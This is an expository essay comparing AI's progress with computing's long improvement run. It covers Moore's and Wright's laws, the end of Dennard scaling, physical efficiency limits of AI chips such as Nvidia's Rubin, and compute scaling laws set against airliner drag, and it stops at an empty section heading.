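# Whether Modern AI Shares the Structural Features Behind Computing's Long Improvement Run

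## Computing's improvement run and how AI can be compared with it

For more than half a century, computing grew cheaper and more powerful by a large and fairly steady percentage every year. Few other technologies have improved so quickly for so long. Passenger jets cruise at about the speed they reached in the 1960s, and nuclear electricity in the United States became more expensive as the industry built more plants. Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved very quickly in the 2020s, and anyone forecasting its progress over the next ten or twenty years must decide which of these precedents to rely on. People who expect AI to keep improving as computing did will make quite different plans from those who expect it to level off as jet speed did or grow more expensive as nuclear power did.

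One way to compare AI with computing is to ask what kept computing improving and then check whether AI has it too. Explanations of computing's run often include five features: physical headroom, falling unit costs, elastic demand, modular recombination and shared roadmaps.

### Moore's law and the price of a calculation

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors (electronic switches) and other components. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who then ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, examined the cost of making each component. Packing more components onto a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a crowded chip is more likely to be defective, so at any given time there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Moore estimated that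 this number was then about 50 and had been doubling every year, and he extrapolated the trend to 65,000 in 1975. He had little evidence for the trend, only five data points according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the idea.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by source in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Those two gains multiply to 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the surface, and thought that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Chip size and line width still had much room to improve, so he expected growth to continue,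 with components doubling about every two years instead of every year. This became the lasting version of Moore's law. As larger chips and finer lines continued the growth, Intel's Pentium held nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, and later chips passed a billion.

Computer buyers are ultimately paying for calculations rather than transistors. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, tracked the cost of standard calculations, starting from clerks who added columns of figures by hand. Between 1850 and 2006 that cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation, and nearly all of the fall came after about 1944. The cost fell roughly 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47% a year after that. It kept falling as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and microprocessors replaced single transistors. *The real cost of sequencing*, a genomics paper that uses chips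 as its comparison, describes such a record as a stack of S-curves, in which the gains from each innovation eventually flatten out and a newer innovation continues the improvement. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that computation was still getting cheaper rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### The experience curve

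Moore's law ties progress to the calendar. An older regularity ties it to production. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright noticed that airplanes became cheaper to build by a steady percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubled. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

c = c₀ × (z / z₀)^(−α)

Here c is the unit cost, z is cumulative output, c₀ and z₀ are their starting values, and α sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−α). The fraction saved per doubling is 1 − 2^(−α), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), like much of the literature, calls the learning rate. For example, an α of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. If the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80, the 4,000th costs $64, and the millionth, after about ten doublings, costs about $11.

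Solar panels are the standard example of a learning curve. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports an average learning rate of 20% for them across many studies. Its own endpoints, $106 a watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019 with about 21 doublings in between, imply a rate closer to 24%.

If cumulative output grows at a constant yearly rate, Wright's law predicts the same kind of exponential fall in price as Moore's law. A product with a 20% learning rate whose cumulative output doubles every two years gets about 11% cheaper every year, and a plot of its price against time cannot show which law is at work. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies. They found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and concluded that the two laws forecast nearly equally well.

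It matters in practice for AI whether making more of something causes it to get cheaper, or whether it would have got cheaper anyway. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) points out that causation can also run the other way, because a lower price leads people to buy more. The Second World War offers an unusually clean test, since the fighting, rather than the price, determined American demand for weapons. Our World in Data takes the Oxford study of that episode as showing that experience drove costs down. RethinkX, a think tank, reports more modestly that, in the same study, rising cumulative output explained about half of the decline and unspecified changes over time explained the rest. On that reading, spending more on production does lead to progress, but a good part of the progress has other causes.

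### The five features and the loop between them

Physical headroom is the gap between a technology's current performance and its physical or mathematical limits. While it lasts, research spending can keep producing improvement. Falling unit costs make more uses economical. Demand is elastic when a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by more than 1%, so an industry's revenue grows even as its product gets cheaper. Modular recombination means that engineers can combine standard parts into new products without redesigning them, so one improvement can spread to many uses. A shared roadmap is a public timetable of targets that lets makers of tools, materials and chips prepare for the same next step at the same time. Moore's law came to serve as such a roadmap, and the Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

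These features reinforce one another. Walden Rhines, who headed the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, described the central loop in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*. Cheaper transistors bring new applications, which raise the volume sold, which lowers the cost again. *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, climateer's blog summary of research on the subject, adds that each further saving is harder to find than the last, and that a growing market pays for the larger factories and research budgets needed to find it.

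Rhines puts the fall in cost per transistor at more than 30% a year for 50 years. If prices fall by 30% a year, the industry has to sell about 43% more transistors every year just to keep its revenue level. The cost of building a chip factory also doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, so transistor sales must grow by about 70% a year for revenue to keep pace. If buyers had responded less to falling prices, the industry would not have had enough revenue to fund the research that lowered them. The research would also have achieved very little if chips had been close to a physical limit. Rhines regards the learning curve as close to a law of nature and expects it to hold indefinitely. The loop in which sales fund research and research lowers prices is weaker support than a law of nature, because it can fail at any of several points.

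### Three ways to price AI

The AI systems discussed here are models, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training builds a model. In the basic form of training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on text, compares its guess at what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters to improve the guess. Inference is running the finished model for users. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and sellers commonly charge by the million tokens. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these quantities, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A machine that did a billion operations a second would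 need about 16 billion years for that.

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on what one prices, but chip performance clearly is. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

The fixed-ability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given score on a given test, and it has fallen much faster than the price of computing power. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used current and historical prices for running standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better chips account for little of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*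 (2026) cites estimates that hardware contributed about 1.3× a year and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute, about 3×. The 3× figure is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it is imprecise. On one test of graduate-level science questions, the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.54× to 6.75×. The overall rate of decline also varies widely with the choice of test, so no single figure can be treated as a constant. Epoch AI reports declines from 9× to 900× a year for different performance milestones.

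Frontier cost is the cost of training the most capable model of the day, or of running it on the hardest tasks it can do, and it has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing about 5× a year, far faster than chips gain in performance per dollar, so spending has to rise.

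Suppose that running a set of test questions on the best available model costs $100. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues report, matching that score two years later would cost between $1 and $4, while running the same questions on the new best model would cost between $900 and $32,000. The price falls sharply for a company that wants a known task done but rises sharply for a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier, so a forecast that confuses the two prices will be badly wrong.

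Computing had a similar split, since transistors got cheaper while the factories that made them got more expensive. Frontier AI costs are therefore rising as chip factory costs did, but faster. Chip factories doubled in cost about every four years, while the record training run has doubled in cost about once a year, based on a tenfold rise since 2023.

### Choosing the features with hindsight

The comparison has a weakness that more data on AI will not fix. People picked out computing's five features after it had succeeded, with only a few disappointing technologies for contrast. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* points to a similar circularity in the study of general purpose technologies, those that affect many sectors of an economy. Scholars put integrated circuits in that class partly because the circuits improved so fast, so fast improvement cannot also predict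 which technologies will belong to it.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses a wider sample, with cost records for 66 technologies. Thirteen showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Only five fell in cost by 30% a year or more: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The next fastest, polyester fiber, fell by about 11% a year. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly by whether data existed, and people probably keep better records of successful products, so even this sample may overstate how much technologies in general improve.

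The five fast cases are also not independent evidence. Constantin argues in *The Enchippening* that this century's famous exponential technologies all come from chipmaking methods. Laser diodes are made with similar processes, and DNA sequencers depend on light sensors and tiny wells that chipmaking techniques can produce. Constantin admits to oversimplifying, and hard disks fit less well because, as Farmer and Lafond note, their performance depends on different physics. Solar panels also used chipmakers' equipment, yet their cost fell by only about 10% a year. Still, the number of independent precedents for a run like computing's is probably closer to two than to five.

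AI's own record is too short to make up for this. Lafond and colleagues give the expected squared error of a simple trend forecast as K²(τ + τ²/m), where K² is the variance of the yearly noise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The transistor series has 37 such changes, so the expected squared error of a ten-year forecast is about 13K². The price of language models at a fixed level of ability has roughly three, which gives about 43K². Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improve fastest are the noisiest.

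The features also overlap, which limits how much a match can prove. This example starts with a five-in-66 chance, about 8%, that a technology improves at a pace like computing's. It assumes, purely for illustration, that each feature is twice as common among the fast improvers as among the rest. If the features were independent, finding all five in AI would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 72%. If they always occurred together because each one contributes to the next, finding all five would be no stronger evidence than finding one, and the chance would rise only to about 14%.

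## Physical headroom in AI hardware

For about three decades, chipmakers had the unusual advantage that shrinking a transistor also made it faster and cheaper and reduced its power use. AI chips still gain from smaller transistors, but they no longer get all of those benefits together. Their remaining headroom has to come from several sources, some of which will run out much sooner than others.

### Why smaller transistors were better

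Each time a circuit on a chip switches between 0 and 1, it charges or discharges the wires and transistors connected to it. The energy this takes is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wires and transistors hold per volt. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out the effects of dividing every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) describes these effects and gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one generation of chips.

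| Quantity | Multiplied by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Circuits per unit of area | κ² | 1.96 |
| Capacitance per circuit | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Energy per switch falls by a factor of κ³ because capacitance contributes one factor of κ and the squared voltage contributes two. Each circuit switches κ times as often, so its power falls by only κ². Since κ² as many circuits fit in the same area, the chip runs no hotter than before. After five generations, a chip of the same size holds 29 times as many circuits and runs 5.4 times as fast on the same power.

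Real chips followed these rules loosely. Their supply voltage stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s because the rest of the computer was designed for that voltage. Voltage then fell, but power per unit of area kept rising, partly because designers raised clock speeds faster than the rules allowed.

Jeffrey Funk, who studies how technologies improve, argues that few technologies benefit from being made smaller in this way. Engines, ships and chemical plants tend to benefit from being made larger, because a vessel's volume grows faster than the surface its builders must pay for. But larger machines are harder to build and need enough customers in one place. An airliner has to fit its passengers, and a solar panel needs area to catch sunlight. A transistor needs very little matter because it only has to represent a 0 or a 1. Funk's argument fits the five fastest improvers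 in Farmer and Lafond's sample, from transistors to DNA sequencing, since all benefit from packing more working parts into less space. But it is an explanation of known successes, so it has the same hindsight problem as the five features.

### How Dennard scaling ended

The scaling rules require voltage to fall as transistors shrink, but it stopped falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off. To run a circuit at a lower voltage without slowing it down, engineers must also lower the threshold voltage at which its transistors turn on, which makes them leak more. Even in an ideal conventional transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases leakage tenfold, and lowering it by 180 millivolts increases leakage a thousandfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the 60-millivolt figure.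 Shrinking the transistor does not help, because this figure depends on temperature rather than size.

The Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) identifies two limits the industry reached. Voltage was hard to reduce below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. The post dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when processor clock speeds stopped rising.

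The effect on heat follows from the table. If dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4 while voltage stays fixed, energy per switch falls only to 71% of its old value. Because almost twice as many circuits fit in the same area, power per unit of area rises by 40% at the same clock speed. If the clock speed also rises by a factor of 1.4, it nearly doubles. A few generations of such scaling would produce more heat than any practical cooling system could remove.

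Chipmakers responded partly by changing the materials and shapes of transistors. Hafnium-based insulators could be thicker without weakening the gate's control of the transistor. From 2012, chipmakers built finFETs, transistors with a raised channel that the gate surrounds on several sides, so that much less current leaks. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors with the leakage reported for older designs would waste about 520 watts, compared with about 0.01 watts for the same number of finFETs.

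The larger change was to do more things at once instead of doing each one faster. If halving a processor core's speed lets its voltage fall by 30%, two such cores do the same total work as one fast core for about half the power. Many programs cannot use the extra core because each step has to wait for the one before. But AI models consist largely of multiplications of big tables of numbers, and a chip can do thousands of the individual multiplications at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of small arithmetic units, were well suited to this work, so the end of Dennard scaling hurt AI less than it hurt most software.

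### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At temperature T that heat is at least

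E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the limit in 1961.

A current AI chip uses about 23 million times the Landauer limit per operation. According to Nvidia's specifications, its Rubin GPU, now in full production, can do 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts the chip's maximum power at 2,300 watts, which works out to about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation.

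Rubin's headroom is far smaller than 23 million-fold, because a floating-point operation involves far more than one bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which roughly 30 switch in a typical operation. Including the circuits that direct the calculation could raise the number of switches to 3,000. Each switch also needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy or more, since otherwise random thermal motion would too often turn a 0 into a 1. Ho and colleagues therefore allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. Multiplying the two ranges puts the minimum energy per operation between 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Rubin uses between about 22 and 73,000 times that.

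*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, the one way around Landauer's limit. If a computer can always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, it erases no information, so the limit does not apply. This requires circuits that move charge gradually and recover most of its energy, and no commercial AI chip works this way.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

Chips use energy to charge the wires between transistors as well as to run the transistors themselves, and Ho and colleagues conclude that the wires probably now use more. A wire's capacitance per centimeter depends little on how small the chip's features are, and it has stayed near 2 picofarads since at least 2007. Engineers can save energy by shortening the wires or by lowering the voltage, which is about 0.7 volts today, but Ho and colleagues doubt that practical circuits will work below about 0.1 volts.

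Conventional (CMOS) chips lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. One estimate, which combines the energy used by transistors and wires, puts their maximum efficiency at about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, which accounted for most AI chip spending in 2023. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, at one standard deviation.

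Rubin is about 310 times below the same ceiling in 4-bit operations and about 170 times below it in 16-bit operations. The figures differ because Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On Rubin at full power, it uses only about nine times as much, because part of a chip's energy goes to work that does not shrink with the number of bits.

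Even if the ceiling is a few hundred times higher, engineers may not know how to reach it. The industry's own roadmap projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, though Ho and colleagues call the roadmap pessimistic on this point. Squaring that ratio gives a density gain of about 1.6 times, less than one traditional doubling. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* notes that the roadmap's warning is based on a projected minimum useful size for transistors, so better manufacturing tools alone would not remove the problem. Stacking circuits in layers can still raise density, but the heat from every layer has to escape.

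The estimate also leaves out designs that could exceed the ceiling, including reversible logic, analog circuits and chips that calculate inside their memory. These designs give AI hardware some chance of the kind of new S-curve that kept computing improving after vacuum tubes. None yet has the decades of manufacturing experience behind conventional chips.

### Gains that run out after a few steps

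Much of the recent progress in AI chips has come from using less precise numbers. Models once did most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, and chips now also support 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers, take up less memory and take less energy to move. But only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each halving doubled speed, as the step from 8 to 4 bits does on Rubin, the two together would quadruple it. The gain would be smaller if models needed more parameters to make up for the lost precision.

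Rubin's efficiency gain over the H100 depends heavily on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin at full power does only about 1.2 times as many operations per joule as the H100. When 4-bit operations on Rubin are compared with 16-bit operations on the H100, the gain is almost 11-fold. A fairer measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so that halving precision to double speed doesn't count as a gain. By that measure, Rubin is about 2.7 times as efficient. The 16-bit figure understates engineering progress because Nvidia chose to use Rubin's extra transistors for lower-precision arithmetic.

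Rubin can also store model parameters in slightly less than 4 bits each. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that the chip can store each parameter as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, with one table for every 512 parameters. Including the tables, this takes 3.125 bits per parameter. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes about a quarter less storage in this format than in a common 4-bit format. The chip still multiplies in 8 bits, so the format reduces memory use and data movement but not arithmetic.

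Chips can also skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's headline speed for Rubin, 50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, depends on how many zeros the data contain. The speed is 35 × 10¹⁵ when the chip does every multiplication. Earlier chips offered a similar feature that forced half the values in a model to be zero, but Chu and colleagues report that programmers mostly ignored the feature because it made models less accurate.

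Specialization is another source of gains, but a limited one, because a chip that does little except multiply has little overhead left to remove. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy handling instructions, while an AI chip can share one instruction among many arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a third of them are used for those operations, the chip uses about ten times as many as a bare multiplier would need. Specialization could therefore save perhaps another factor of ten, but it would make the chip less useful if AI methods change. The estimated ceiling of a few hundredfold already includes this saving.

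Larger packages, which hold several pieces of silicon that work as one chip, raise performance without making each transistor better. Rubin joins two main pieces, each about as large as the printing equipment can make, and carries 336 billion transistors, 60% more than its predecessor, Blackwell. Chu and colleagues trace its 3.5-fold gain in 4-bit speed over the GB200, a Blackwell chip, to three changes:

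- 1.4 times as many processing blocks
- twice as much low-precision arithmetic per block in each clock cycle
- a 25% faster clock

Maximum power also rose, from 1,000–1,400 watts to 2,300 watts, so performance per watt at full power rose by a factor of only about 1.5 to 2.1. Some of the extra speed came directly from extra power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia raised the chip's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts as it increased clock speed and memory bandwidth.

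### Memory and the links between chips

Fetching numbers from memory can take far more energy than multiplying them. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collect, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations. Ho and colleagues' ceiling mainly accounts for short wires inside the arithmetic unit, so it is probably too optimistic for work that reads memory constantly.

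Generating text is work of that kind, because a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token. A 4-bit parameter occupies half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so each byte read supports four operations. At the memory speed of 19.2 terabytes a second listed on Nvidia's product page, Rubin can do about 1,800 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. (An Nvidia engineering post gives a peak of 22 terabytes a second.) When serving a single user, the chip would therefore use about 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity.

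Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that they can use each parameter they read for many tokens. Rubin needs to process roughly 400 to 450 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. But each user's conversation takes up memory, and serving many users together slows each response. The imbalance grew in the latest generation, because Rubin's 4-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB200's while its memory bandwidth is at most 2.8 times as high. Rubin has the same memory capacity as the GB300, a later Blackwell chip.

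The largest models do not fit on one chip, and links between chips are even slower than memory. According to the product page, Rubin exchanges data with other chips in its rack at 3 terabytes a second, about a sixth of the speed of its own memory. The network between racks gives each chip about 0.45 terabytes a second. Better cables can narrow these gaps, but signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers only 16 centimeters in one H100 clock cycle. Chips at opposite ends of a building therefore cannot behave like one big chip.

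Measurements of complete systems reflect these bottlenecks. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a GB200 rack. Ibarra and colleagues compared early Rubin results from the cloud company CoreWeave with those from Blackwell systems. The tenfold gain appears at one response speed, about 150 tokens a second per user, and only against a GB200 running 2025 software. Against a GB300 with software from July 2026, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many around 200. Much of the advertised gain thus comes from comparing Rubin with a system that lacked a year of software improvements.

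### How fast chips are improving

Performance per watt in leading AI hardware rises 40% a year, according to Rahman (2024) in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that computing's energy efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000, or about 59% a year, and every 2.7 years after that, or about 29% a year. AI chips have thus improved faster than computing in general has since 2000, but more slowly than it did before then. Adjusted for precision, the gain from the H100 to Rubin is about 28% a year if the two chips are four years apart.

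If AI hardware improves by 40% a year, it would take another 15 to 17 years to get from Rubin to the conventional ceiling, or roughly 10 to 22 years allowing for uncertainty in the ceiling. At 29% a year, the same improvement would take 20 to 22 years by the central estimate. AI hardware therefore has room for a substantial run, though probably a much shorter one than computing's half century unless a different kind of chip takes over.

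Performance per dollar has risen faster than performance per watt. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), after adjusting for numerical precision. It rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, so they don't account for the time chips spend waiting for memory. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed alone grew 36% a year, with further gains from new number formats and specialized arithmetic units.

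Price also depends on profit margins, which have nothing to do with physics. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip bought at the end of 2025. Much of that difference is because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large margin. Competition could cut that margin and make AI chips cheaper for a while, even if the chips stopped improving.

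Energy efficiency will eventually limit how far the price of computation can fall, too. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. If performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year while energy efficiency did not improve, in about six years the electricity for a given amount of calculation would cost as much as the chips, and further cuts in chip prices would reduce the total cost less and less.

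### What the brain's 20 watts can show

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, less than a hundredth of what one Rubin GPU can draw. People who expect large gains in AI hardware often correctly cite this as proof that physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power. The brain works near room temperature, so it has no thermodynamic advantage over a chip.

The headroom this implies depends on how many operations per second it would take to match a brain, which nobody knows. If it takes 10¹⁵, the brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only about three times Rubin's peak rate for 4-bit numbers. If it takes 10¹⁷, the brain is more than 300 times as efficient as Rubin and almost exactly at the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips. If it takes 10¹³, Rubin is already far more efficient than the brain, and the brain's advantage must come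 from better methods rather than better hardware.

The brain shows nothing about the limits of conventional chips, which come from the chips' own wires and voltages. Brains send slow signals through wet tissue, store memories in the same connections that process them, and grow without a factory. Skeptics conclude from these differences that the brain shows nothing about silicon at all. But the electronics that most resemble the brain are analog circuits and in-memory computing, which Ho and colleagues' ceiling excludes. Engineers can build both out of silicon, and the brain is some evidence that such designs are worth pursuing. A forecast for the next ten years should give the brain little weight and rely on measured trends in chips that factories can already make.

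## What each gain in ability costs in compute

Better chips make calculations cheaper, but people who use AI care about what a model can do. The value of cheaper calculation therefore depends on how much a model improves when a laboratory uses ten or a hundred times as much compute on it. By the measure that researchers can predict best, the model improves only a little. Adding compute improves it much less than adding engine power speeds up an airliner, and even that gain was too small for airliners to keep getting faster.

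### How error falls with size and data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. The usual measure of error is the loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the loss at that point is −ln p, and the model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula at the AI laboratory DeepMind:

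L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because no model can always predict which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. Their sum is the reducible loss. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

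DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. At that loss, Chinchilla typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, while a perfect predictor would give it about 18%.

Training takes about 6ND operations, because each parameter needs roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. For a fixed amount of compute, the formula gives the lowest loss when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is compute. Both loss terms then shrink at the same rate:

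reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

Doubling compute therefore removes about 10% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times as much compute. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If laboratories can keep paying for that growth, a 90-fold increase takes a little under three years.

### Why an earlier fit gave a million

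Two years before the DeepMind work, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a simpler curve in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In their formula, the whole loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

The two results differ so much mainly because they describe different halvings. The OpenAI formula has no E, so it predicts that enough compute would eventually reduce the loss to zero. Under the DeepMind formula, nobody could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because no amount of compute brings it below 1.69. Halving only the reducible part lowers the total from 1.94 to 1.81, a fall of about 6%. The OpenAI curve would put the cost of a 6% fall at only about four times the compute. So although 90 sounds far better than a million, the DeepMind fit is actually the more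 pessimistic of the two for a model as good as Chinchilla. (The laboratories used different texts, so this comparison is rough.)

Both curves can still fit the same measurements over a limited range. When the reducible part is about a third of the total loss, an exponent of 0.154 on that part looks like an exponent of 0.05 on the total. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) confirms that leaving out E makes the exponents look far too small.

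The two laboratories also disagreed about how to use extra compute. For ten times the compute, OpenAI's fit implied using about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes as a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. DeepMind's earlier Gopher model had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. To match Chinchilla's loss with Gopher's proportions, DeepMind would have needed about four times Gopher's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites experiments in which the disagreement was traced to how researchers counted operations and set up training, in particular the size of the early adjustments to the parameters.

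Later work has also revised the DeepMind numbers. DeepMind never released its raw measurements, so Besiroglu and colleagues transcribed 245 of them from the published charts, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains. Their 2024 refit raised the exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37, which means that halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute, rather than about 90. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* argues that the formula itself has no theoretical basis and generally fits worse than standard machine-learning methods. The figure of 90 is therefore only a rough guide, but the returns still diminish steeply after all of these corrections.

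### Drag and the speed of airliners

Air resistance, or drag, grows with the square of speed:

F = ½ρv²C_dA

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is speed, A is the vehicle's area and C_d is a number that depends mostly on the vehicle's shape. Power is force times speed, so the power needed to overcome drag grows with the cube of speed. Doubling speed takes eight times the power but only four times the energy per kilometer, because the trip lasts half as long.

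Jet airliners reduced drag by flying at around 11 kilometers, where the air is about 30% as dense as at sea level. But near the speed of sound, shock waves form over the wings and C_d rises sharply, so airliners cruise just below that point, at roughly 80–85% of the speed of sound. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but it produced about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. It used several times as much fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and the last retired in 2003.

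As with speed, each further improvement in AI takes a multiple of the previous input, but the multiple is much larger. Doubling speed takes eight times the power, while halving a model's reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times the compute. AI has kept improving anyway because compute, unlike jet fuel, gets cheaper very quickly. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, as it has since 2023, better chips alone would provide 90 times the compute for the same money in about 11 years, and better training methods shorten that time.

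AI also has no known equivalent of the sound barrier. Loss has fallen smoothly as compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, although the irreducible loss, E, sets a floor for predicting text. But the price of compute is not guaranteed to keep falling, and if it stopped, costs would rise more steeply with each gain for AI developers than they did for aircraft designers.

### The case that returns are poor

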